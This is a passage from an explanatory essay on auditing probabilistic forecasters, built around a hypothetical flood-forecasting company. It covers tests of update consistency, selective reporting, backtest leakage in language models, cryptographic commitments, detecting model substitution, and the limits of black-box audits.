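| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 100% (the flood) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Simple algebra shows that the excess on each change, from p to the next value p′, is

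(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p).

The first factor is known when the company publishes p, and the second averages zero if the forecasts are a martingale. The excess is also the profit of a trader who bets every day that the forecast will move back towards 50%. When the forecast is 80%, the trader sells 0.6 of a ticket and buys it back at 40 cents a ticket, gaining 24 cents. At 40%, the trader buys 0.2 of a ticket and gains 12 cents when Alder floods and the ticket pays out. This is the trade Taleb had in mind, with a rule for how much to buy or sell.

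One week with an excess of 0.36 doesn't prove that the forecasts are inconsistent, because a sound forecaster will sometimes have such a week. A coherent forecaster who receives unlikely news can follow any path between 0% and 100%. The only outright contradiction is a forecast that reaches 0% or 100% and then changes.

A single path can still be very improbable. If a consistent forecast starts at 50% and ends with a known outcome, its expected movement is 0.25. Movement is never negative, so it can reach 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the 5% threshold is no higher than about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests it is about 1.31. One swing across FiveThirtyEight's whole range, from 55% to 85%, adds only 0.09, so even using the lower figure, the forecast would have needed about fifteen such swings before its path alone became strong evidence against it.

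A series of forecasts with very little movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is never suspicious by itself. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe on one of the many days left. If he makes none, his chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the squared changes add up to almost zero.

### A wrong starting point also fails the test

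An auditor with many paths can compare the average excess with its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A 10% flood forecast has an expected movement of 0.09, so the auditor needs at least 34 resolved forecasts of that kind, and more if towns tend to flood at the same time.

A significant excess can come from wrong starting beliefs as well as from bad updating. Suppose the company gives Alder a 90% chance of flooding on certain days, learns nothing more before each day arrives, and Alder floods on only 60% of them. The company had nothing to update on, yet the average excess is (1 − 1.8) × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.24. If it had said 70% when the right number was 90%, the average would have been −0.08. The average is sure to be zero only if the company updates correctly and its distribution fits what happens, so this is a joint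 test of its updating and its starting beliefs.

The test also misses predictable changes from 50%, where the factor 1 − 2p is zero. A forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. The auditor should therefore also check whether the average change is zero. In simulations with 100 paths, where the forecaster started at 60% instead of 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's test detected the error 6% of the time, and the check on the average change detected it 52% of the time.

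The test finds faults that calibration misses. Suppose each day's river reading is right three times in four about whether a flood is coming, and a company starting from 50% uses only the latest reading. Its forecast is always 75% or 25%, and both numbers are perfectly calibrated. But the company ignores the information in earlier readings, so its forecast keeps jumping without becoming more certain. After a forecast of 75%, the next day's forecast averages only 56%, so a subscriber can predict an average fall.

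Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three kinds of forecaster.

| Forecaster | Number of forecasts | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers predicting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a website whose algorithm gives each baseball team's chance of winning during a game | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches | 7.4 million | 1.05 |

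The volunteers moved their forecasts 20% too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Betfair's figure fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. FanGraphs' forecasts moved too little. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in past games, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed, so a lead that once won 90% of games now wins more.

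Opposite errors can cancel out in an overall average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much long before the result and too little shortly before it. An auditor of the flood company should therefore test Sunday's and Thursday's forecasts separately as well as together.

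### Noise looks like overreaction

Random error in the published numbers can make the company appear to overreact even if its underlying model updates perfectly, because the error adds movement without adding information. If each forecast is the correct probability plus an independent error with standard deviation σ, the expected excess rises by 2σ² with every change. Suppose the company's forecasts for a day start at 30% and carry random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Over four revisions and the outcome, the errors add 5 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.025, which is about 12% of the initial uncertainty of 0.21.

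Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise could explain the volunteers' result only if the typical error at a forecast of 50% were about 13 points, which they consider implausibly large. They also question whether an auditor should always excuse noise, since large random changes in someone's beliefs also depart from correct updating.

An auditor can get a clue to whether noise caused an excess by recalculating it with fewer forecasts. The balance between movement and uncertainty holds for any selection of times chosen without looking at the forecasts. Using only Sunday's forecast, Thursday's forecast and the outcome leaves two changes instead of five, so the excess due to noise drops from 0.025 to 0.010. An excess from a steady but wrong forecast, like the 90% that should have been 60%, stays the same.

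### Predicting the next revision

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when it is made. A weaker requirement is that revisions can't be predicted from past forecasts alone, since the forecaster already knew those. Nordhaus tested this by regressing each revision on the one before it, using forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, a revision in one direction tended to be followed by another in the same direction.

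Revisions that tend to continue in the same direction suggest that forecasters take in news too slowly. Suppose the flood company raises Alder's Friday forecast by 10 points on Tuesday. If rises of that size are followed on average by another 4 points on Wednesday, the company should have raised the forecast by 14 points on Tuesday. Revisions that tend to reverse suggest overreaction or noise.

Each Friday forecast has only four revisions, too few for a regression. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows that combining the revisions for many events makes Nordhaus's test more powerful. The flood company's 18,250 town-days a year give about 54,750 pairs of successive revisions, although pairs from towns on the same river or days in the same storm aren't independent.

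The regression is better than the movement test at detecting a forecaster who overshoots and corrects the mistake the next day, but worse at detecting one who gives each piece of news too much weight. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 paths, the movement test detected the second kind of forecaster 62% of the time, compared with 14% for the best regression.

Auditors can also predict revisions from information outside the record, but that doesn't make the forecasts inconsistent, because a forecaster's revisions have to be unpredictable only from what the forecaster knows. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compares an official American forecast, the National Blend of Models, with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. When the two disagreed, the official forecast later moved towards the market about four times as far as the market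 moved towards it. In Chicago, the market price barely changed just before or after the official forecast was revised by one degree Fahrenheit. The official forecast was therefore slow to reflect information that traders already had.

### Earlier forecasts against later ones

Forecasts for the same event should improve as the event approaches, and by a definite amount. If a company's forecasts fit events and it updates correctly,

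early Brier score − late Brier score = average of (late forecast − early forecast)².

An early forecast's error is the late forecast's error plus the revision between them. If the forecasts are consistent, these two parts are uncorrelated, because the company knew the revision when it made the late forecast and the remaining error averages zero. The average squared revision should therefore equal the drop in Brier score. If Sunday's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.085 and Thursday's have one of 0.060, the average squared revision should be 0.025. If it is 0.040, the forecasts changed more than their improvement in accuracy justifies.

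By the same reasoning, the Brier score should not get worse as the event approaches, and the forecasts should spread further from their average. Patton and Timmermann built tests of forecast rationality on bounds like these in 2012. An auditor can check the spread without waiting to see whether any floods occur. If Thursday's forecasts were usually closer to the average than Sunday's forecasts for the same days, the company would be losing information as the week went on.

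### Checking updates against published conditionals

The flood company sometimes publishes the chance of a flood if a particular event occurs. On Monday, it gives a 20% chance that the upstream dam will open and a 60% chance that Alder will flood if it does. If the dam opens on Tuesday and the company learns nothing else, its new forecast for Alder should be 60%.

If the company says 45% instead, it can answer that the rain also stopped, and the auditor can't prove otherwise from one case. But over many openings, the other news should average out. Suppose the dam opens on 40 occasions and the new forecasts average 45%, while the conditional forecasts averaged 60%. If individual forecasts vary by about 20 points and the occasions are independent, the standard error is about three points, so the gap is nearly five standard errors. Checking the 60% against actual floods on the same days would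 give a standard error of nearly eight points, because floods either happen or don't, which makes them vary more than forecasts.

Clayton found no riskless profit in the election case, but a trader could make one here by knowing on Monday that the company would put the chance of a flood at 45% if the dam opened. On Monday the trader sells the company a called-off flood ticket for 60 cents and 0.15 of a ticket on the dam opening for 3 cents. If the dam opens, the trader buys a flood ticket for 45 cents to cover the first sale, gains 15 cents on the pair, and pays 15 cents on the dam ticket. If the dam stays shut, the trader refunds the 60 cents and owes nothing. The trader keeps 3 cents either way. The philosopher David Lewis devised this form of Dutch book, which works only if the trader knows the forecaster's updating rule in advance.

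How the company hears about the dam also matters. If newspapers report openings only when heavy rain makes them dangerous, a company that learns of an opening from a newspaper also learns that there is heavy rain, so its forecast should be above 60%.

The auditor can remove these doubts, given query access, by repeating the query with one added sentence reporting that the dam has opened. Filbry and colleagues tested AI agents similarly. They gave each model a starting distribution and some experimental results, then compared its new probabilities with the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating on evidence.

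### Tests on AI systems

An auditor who can query an AI model can also test how it updates, separately from how well its forecasts match the world, by having the model generate the new data itself. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave language models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more. On average, a model's predictions after the invented flips should match its predictions before them, because it has learned nothing new. Over 25 invented flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, their predictions drifted more often. When the test used numbers drawn from a bell curve instead, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

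These models are now old, but the method still applies. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends it to ordinary question answering, where there may be no correct distribution to compare with. It tracks how a model's predictions change as the model reads its own earlier answers. An auditor could ask the flood company's system to generate many versions of tomorrow's weather, forecast the chance of a flood on Friday after each one, and compare the average with today's forecast.

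*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines how models' stated beliefs change during reasoning by regressing each change on the belief before it. The martingale property requires a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. The study tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions and decisions about accepting scientific papers, with three kinds of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions.

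On forecasting questions, the slope averaged 0.037, so beliefs of 90% and 10% would move apart by about three points at each step, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. He and colleagues call this entrenchment. They found that setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but not on the decisions on papers.

A positive slope could also arise without entrenchment if a model's first answers were too cautious, because further reasoning should then move them away from 50%. The link with worse accuracy counts against this explanation, but only among poor forecasters. Even the setups with a score near zero did only slightly better than always saying 50%.

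He and colleagues also had to infer the beliefs, by having another language model estimate them from the text of the reasoning. Two human raters' estimates correlated with that model's at 0.88 and 0.72. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that random errors in such estimates push the slope below zero, because an estimate that is too high raises the starting belief and makes the next change look like a fall. These errors therefore can't have produced the positive slopes, and the true slopes may be larger.

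Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault in newer systems. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds, with new results after each. They measured the models' beliefs about which ingredients belonged in the best combination, using both the models' written reasoning and the experiments they chose. In all six datasets where beliefs could be measured, the models overreacted to new results, and their first revision was about three times as large as later ones.

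They first corrected both tests for noise. Without the correction, a perfectly rational simulated agent with noisy readings would have appeared to overreact, with an excess movement of 0.024 and a slope of −0.035. The correction brought both figures close to zero. It assumes that reading errors in different rounds are unrelated, which would be false if the model that reads the reasoning made the same error every time.

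The two studies need not conflict, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without new data, while Akke and colleagues gave theirs new data every round. A forecasting system might become entrenched in its view when there is no news and overreact when there is, and a test that averaged over both cases could detect neither error. A test on a short record could also miss errors. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, models' updates resembled correct ones at first but did so less as the games went on.

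Published records for AI forecasters rarely contain repeated forecasts of one event. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built an environment that can produce them, with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. Agents research an event as of one date and return to it at later dates. Carrying a notebook of earlier beliefs reduced the resources they used for research but did not consistently improve their forecasts. An agent without a notebook has no record of its earlier forecasts, so its successive forecasts will be consistent only if it weighs the old evidence the same way each time.

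### When the forecaster changes

All these tests assume that one forecaster issued the whole sequence. Suppose the flood company replaces its model on Wednesday night, and the new model gives Alder a 50% chance of flooding on Friday when the old one would have given 30% on the same data. Subscribers see the forecast jump 20 percentage points with no change in the weather. Each model may be consistent by itself, but an outsider who doesn't know about the replacement will mistake the jump for an overreaction.

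Replacing the model once affects about 200 of the 73,000 revisions the company makes each year, so it would hardly change the averages. The problem is much larger for forecasts that stay open for a long time. If a climate-risk firm estimates a house's flood risk decades ahead, most changes in the published number may come from new versions of the model rather than from changes to the house or the river.

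Announcing a new model doesn't excuse every jump in the forecasts. A company that knows it will improve its model should already be publishing its best guess of what the better model will show. If each new version raises the risk for most towns, subscribers can predict the next rise, and the company should have raised its numbers earlier. But an outsider can look for that pattern only if the record shows which version produced each forecast. Otherwise the company can blame any inconsistency on a change of model.

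## Whether the record is complete, dated and from one system

Tests of calibration, coherence and time consistency all assume that the company hasn't left out any forecasts, written any after the event, or changed the system without telling anyone. A company that can do any of these things doesn't need to hedge to game a calibration test.

### One perfect record in 1,024

Suppose 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. One person with 1,024 accounts can guarantee a perfect record. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, so he can predict a different one from each account and delete the accounts that were wrong.

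If 1,024 accounts each make a different sequence of ten yes-or-no calls, an auditor might see only the account that got all ten right. Betting everything at even odds on each of that account's calls would have turned $1 into $1,024, far more than the $20 that counts as strong evidence in the betting test. Bettors who followed the other 1,023 accounts would have lost everything, so the average across all the accounts is exactly $1. The betting test limits false alarms to 5% for a forecaster the auditor chose before the results came in, but not for one picked because of them.

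An auditor who knew about all 1,024 accounts could demand 1,024 times as much evidence, which would mean turning $1 into $20,480, and nobody could do that by betting on ten tosses. But the surviving record contains no trace of the deleted accounts. The best defence is to test only forecasts made after the day the auditor first heard of the forecaster. The lucky account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also calling the next ten tosses correctly.

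A company can also delete individual forecasts. Suppose the flood company states 10% on 1,000 occasions and 150 floods follow. If it deletes 56 of the forecasts that preceded floods, 94 floods remain in 944 forecasts, which is almost exactly 10%. Subscribers can catch this by counting the forecasts, because the company promises 50 every day. If a forecaster has no schedule, nobody can tell a deleted forecast from one it never made.

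Selection is easier still when one guess affects many forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, who could pick a winner of the 2024 presidential election and answer every other question as if that result were certain. The record would be terrible if the guess was wrong, but half the time the guess would be right and the record would beat a calibrated rival's. A company that entered two systems, one for each possible winner, would be certain of an excellent record to advertise.

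Choosing among methods has the same effect as choosing among forecasters. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) measures that effect for a commercial detector that lists research topics likely to grow. A topic counts as a success if its yearly number of publications triples within three years and reaches 100. For 2017 to 2022, random picks from the detector's own candidates would have produced about 27 successes in 120. Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, each time keeping the best score among the hundreds of methods tried during development, and the highest score from any shuffle was 47. The detector scored 85, but Gracia spent months developing it with those outcomes known and does not publish how it works.

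### Forecasts made after the event

The simplest fraud is to write a forecast after the event and backdate it, or to change it without notice once the river has risen. The date on a web page doesn't prove when a forecast was written, because the page's owner can type any date. Subscribers who saved the company's daily emails could expose the change, but a new customer who sees only the archive on the company's website could not.

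Companies also openly make forecasts after the event, which they call backtesting. They run today's system as if it were an earlier date and compare its answers with what happened. This produces years of results in an afternoon, but the results are meaningful only if the system had no information from after that date. Even simple models can fail this condition. Gracia found that the test of one revision of the detector had used data up to 2025 for every past year, so the revision judged topics as of 2021 using the later decline in COVID-19 publications. Without the later data, it performed far worse than the version it was meant to improve.

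Language models are much harder to backtest because their training text contains years of news. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe three ways later information leaks into these tests.

The questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already no. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had settled early in this way. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can also reveal their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80%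 of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by exploiting such patterns.

Web search is the second way later information can leak in. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but a page's content can change while its date stays the same. A search limited to January to September 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently ranks the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

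The third route is the training cutoff, the date after which a model supposedly has no data. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When the researchers told that model its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

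### How much leakage is worth

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that it doesn't work. They examined five leading models' scores on only the ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. Four of the five did better on the earlier of these questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. A model legitimately knows more about events soon after its training ends than about events a year later. Leakage and legitimate knowledge both depend on the distance from the cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of scored questions can separate them. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either.

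A vague memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose a model with no such memory would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.16. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the error drops to 0.04, which is three quarters of the gain from forecasting 100%.

To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text), except that invented news reports in the text stated the outcomes of forecasting questions for only one copy. One report per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and sixty-four by 0.063. Scores on questions without reports did not improve. For comparison, the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested on Polymarket questions beat a constant forecast by 0.02 to 0.03.

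Zhang and Stadie propose comparing the backtest with evidence from outside it. Without leakage, a model's accuracy should decline gradually over time, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests leakage. Alternatively, the auditor can use a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose accuracy declines over time in the same way. If the tested model scores 0.05 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the second model scores 0.02 better on the same comparison, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.03. Correcting for it raises a reported Brier score of 0.15 to 0.18.

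Zhang and Stadie found one clear drop. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is good evidence of leakage but a poor measure of its size. In the experiment with planted reports, the drop at the cutoff was 0.052 when the true average gain per question was 0.024, partly because the planted outcomes also made the model's later forecasts worse. When they compared GPT-5.5 and three other models with clean models from different companies, they found no significant drop, but those comparisons could have missed any effect below 0.05 to 0.11.

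Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look at a model's stated reasons instead of its scores. They split each explanation into single claims and check when each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one moves the forecast. The table shows what share of that influence came from claims nobody could have known on the forecast date. Each range covers three models.

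| What the model could use | Questions settled before every model's cutoff | Questions settled after every model's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge, with an instruction to respect the date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| The same, plus web search restricted by date | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Search, plus a step that removes claims from after the date | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

The right-hand column shows leakage from the search engine alone, because the models could not have memorised those outcomes. With only the date filter, about a sixth of the influence on the forecast came from later material. On the older questions, removing late claims cut leakage by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But the method examines only what a model writes down, so a model whose training data contained the outcome could still justify the right forecast using only old facts.

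### Committing in advance

Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid leakage, but customers need to know that the company made them before the outcomes were known. A company that charges for early access may not want to publish its forecasts right away. It can instead publish a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of the forecasts, before the events happen, then release the forecasts later so that customers can check them against it.

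1. On Monday evening the company writes a file with Tuesday's 50 forecasts and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. It puts the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.
3. It publishes the code somewhere it cannot alter later, such as a newspaper or the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy.
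4. On Wednesday it releases the file and the salt. Anyone can recompute the code and compare it with Monday's.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties a commitment needs. It is binding if the company cannot later open it to a different file, and hiding if the code reveals nothing about the contents. Hiding depends on the salt. If the company committed to a single whole percentage for Alder without one, a rival could compute the codes for all 101 possible values and see which matched.

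A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The owner of the 1,024 coin-tossing accounts could commit to all 1,024 sequences before the first toss and reveal only the correct one. The revealed commitment would be genuine and correctly dated, but it would not be evidence of skill.

The company should therefore announce in advance the list of questions, where it will publish its codes, how many there will be and when it will open them. Customers should count any code left unopened as a failed forecast. Publishing one code every evening for the same 50 towns meets these conditions. The company could still run a second series under another name, which hashing can't prevent. Customers would need a way to find out who owns each name, or a law requiring the company to publish all its forecasts.

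### Forecasts on a public ledger

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting contest for AI agents that runs on a public blockchain. Each round has about seven questions from Polymarket. Before a deadline, each agent posts a code computed from the round number, the agent's probabilities and a salt. After the deadline, the agent reveals its probabilities, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the code. The program takes the outcomes from the same public system that Polymarket uses, then calculates the Brier score and by how much the agent beat the market price. Agents cannot copy one another's forecasts, and nobody, including the organisers, can rewrite an agent's history. Every agent gets the same questions, so an agent that answers only the easy ones leaves visible gaps.

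Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that agents cannot selectively report such a record. This is true of a single agent, but an owner with many agents can report selectively, because anyone can register and the limit of one commitment per round applies to each agent, not each owner. Suppose someone registers 1,000 agents that copy the market price and move it two points up or down at random. If the market prices are right and close to 50%, about 20 of these agents would beat the market by a statistically significant margin after 350 forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that 350 forecasts are also needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of 0.02. Their published results come from a simulation, with live results to follow.

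Gracia uses commitments for predictions that will take years to settle. It has sealed the detector's six lists of 20 topics until their outcomes are known, in early 2029 for five lists and early 2030 for the sixth. For the last two lists, Gracia also committed to the pool of candidates, so readers can later calculate how well random picks from the same pool would have done. Each position on those two lists has its own salt, so Gracia can reveal one topic without revealing the others.

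Five of the six lists start from the same date, 30 June 2025, and come from different versions of the detector, so one may do well by luck. Gracia guards against this by stating now that only the fifth and sixth test the version behind the published results. Gracia also withdrew some earlier lists because they repeated topics, and declared this in a later sealed document. But readers need Gracia's agreement to see the sealed documents. The public can verify when each document existed but cannot count the lists inside it. The timestamps also show that Gracia sealed the fifth list fifteen months after its starting date, when much of the evidence about which topics were growing already existed.

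### Which system produced the numbers

A complete and correctly dated record can still mix several systems. Suppose floods followed 40% of the old model's 30% forecasts but follow only 20% of the new model's. If each model produced half of the 30% forecasts in the flood company's record, the combined record looks perfectly calibrated at 30%. But a new customer would get only the new model, whose 30% forecasts are ten percentage points too high.

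Outsiders with query access can test whether a provider has switched systems. Most research on this concerns relays, which resell access to other companies' language models and could save money by quietly substituting a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, rely on the fact that a model asked for a random number picks some numbers more often than others, and that these numbers differ between models.

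The auditor asks the official service five simple questions of this kind, 1,000 times each, and records how often each answer comes up. The auditor then asks the relay the same questions 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets of answers if the same model had produced both. A combined test of the five results gives most weight to the strongest evidence, because a substitute may differ clearly on only one question.

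Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, with 1,000 audits of each. For the four models they examined in detail, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents. That accuracy is a poor guide to the rate of false accusations because it averages over 15 dishonest cases for every honest one. The test could reach it while wrongly accusing 8% of honest relays, and is designed to wrongly accuse 5%. It can also flag an honest relay that has only changed the instructions or settings around the model.

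In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for a signal that survives such changes. They ask a model about obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it often repeats the same wrong answer while other models give different ones. Their test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 46 trials with the genuine model, 30 of them with altered settings. If those trials were independent, the false-alarm rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. When Fang and colleagues audited 28 services on six platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised.

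A relay could defeat either test by recognising the auditor's questions and sending only those to the genuine model. It could also send a fraction of all requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' method still caught 95% of relays that replaced 15% of requests, but only if the relay chose those requests without regard to their content.

The flood company has no official version to compare with, so an auditor would have to compare its current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this for language models. They set each model to give its most likely answer every time and search for short prompts on which two answers are almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so an answer that used to appear half the time stops appearing or appears every time. They record 50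 answers to each of five such prompts, and later send each prompt three times.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine small models that they had altered slightly, and it scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. According to the provider's public log, one of these was the replacement of a model with a completely different one. The other seven are harder to interpret, because new hardware or software can also break a tie without making the answers worse. The method also needs ties, and the researchers found none on about a fifth of the 131 services they searched.

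If the flood model involves no randomness, the test is simpler. The auditor saves one day's weather readings and asks for Alder's probability on them every month. If the answer moves from 30% to 34%, the system has changed. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the system is the same, because the company could keep the old model running just to answer this query.

### Proving which model answered

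A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Balan and colleagues explain how a company could use one to show which model it ran. In January, the flood company would publish a commitment to its model's weights. With each forecast, it would supply a proof that the committed model, run on stated inputs, gave exactly that number. Subscribers could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof would fail if the company switched models or an employee adjusted a number before release.

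The proof covers only the calculation, so it would still be valid if the company fed in false rainfall readings. Customers would also need the readings, ideally with digital signatures from the gauges. Such proofs take a lot of computing, and in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no working system that covered every step from the original data to the final answer.

Companies can also use these proofs to certify quality, for example by proving that a secret model is 99% accurate on a test set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a certificate can mislead when the company knows the test set before it commits to a model. The company can construct training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on those cases and badly elsewhere. One model in the paper was more than 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30%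 accurate on new cases of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not detect this. Of nine published schemes reviewed in the paper, three were open to this attack, and another three would be if the auditor used public test data.

The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but the steps happen in the wrong order. The company must commit to its model first, and the auditor must then test it on cases the company could not have seen or trained on. Floods that haven't happened yet meet this requirement automatically, which gives forecasts an advantage over most other things companies certify.

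Testing on new cases can be a lot of work for the auditor. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to move most of that work to the company without having to trust it. Suppose the auditor wants to catch any accuracy claim that is wrong by five percentage points, which takes on the order of 400 cases. The auditor draws the cases at random, and the company reports whether its model got each one right. To shift the average by five points, the company has to lie about at least 20 of the 400. An auditor who rechecks 60 of them at random will catch at least one lie about 95% of the time.

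In general, for a gap g, the company evaluates about 1/g² cases and the auditor only about 1/g, apart from constant factors. Halving the gap therefore doubles the auditor's evaluations instead of quadrupling them. Couteau and colleagues show that the same approach works for calibration, but they prove that it cannot reduce the number of new cases the auditor has to collect, which stays at about 1/g². The auditor of a flood forecaster would recompute fewer forecasts but wait just as long for the outcomes.

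## What only internal access can establish

Suppose an auditor has the flood company's complete, correctly dated record of last year's 18,250 forecasts and their outcomes. Anyone could write a second program that stores the published forecasts, returns them for those 18,250 cases, and answers 50% for any other case. Its record would be identical to that of the company's program, so both would get the same results on every test of calibration, coherence or time consistency, even though their forecasts would differ from the first morning of the new year.

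A longer record doesn't remove the problem, because the second program can store a longer list. Query access doesn't remove it either, because some other system would give the same answers to the auditor's questions and different answers to all other questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a hidden system without further assumptions.

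How much an auditor can learn from queries depends heavily on assumptions about the model. Suppose the auditor knows that the company uses a logistic regression with ten inputs, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability. If the company doesn't round the probabilities, eleven well-chosen queries are enough to work out the ten weights and the constant, and so predict every answer the model could give. But without internal access, the auditor has to rely on the company's statement that it uses a logistic regression.

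An auditor can assume less by testing a random sample of cases. If the system behaves as the company describes in all of 300 randomly chosen customer cases, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that it departs from that description in fewer than 1% of customer cases. The sample would probably miss a rule that applies only when the river passes its highest recorded level, though that rule could matter more than any other.

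The table lists five claims that the flood company might make and that its record can't confirm.

| The company's claim | Another explanation that fits the same record | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We forecast from rainfall and river levels alone" | It copies the national weather service and makes small changes | The code and a log of its inputs |
| "One model made every forecast" | An employee sets the number on difficult days | Release logs, or the cryptographic proofs described earlier |
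| "The model copes with record floods" | It answers 50% for any river level it has never seen | Queries with invented river levels, or the code |
| "Friday's number rose because of the rain" | A new version of the model went live that night | Both versions, run on the same data |
| "We publish the model's own estimate" | Staff raise low numbers to avoid blame | The model's raw output beside the published number |

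Query access helps with some of these claims if the auditor can supply the inputs. In the historical record, rainfall, river levels and the weather service's forecasts rise and fall together, so a model that used any of them would produce much the same probabilities. An auditor who can change the weather service's forecast while holding rainfall and river levels fixed can see whether the company's probability changes. This test isn't possible if the auditor can only ask "Will Alder flood tomorrow?", because the company then chooses the inputs.

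### Three probabilities from one language model

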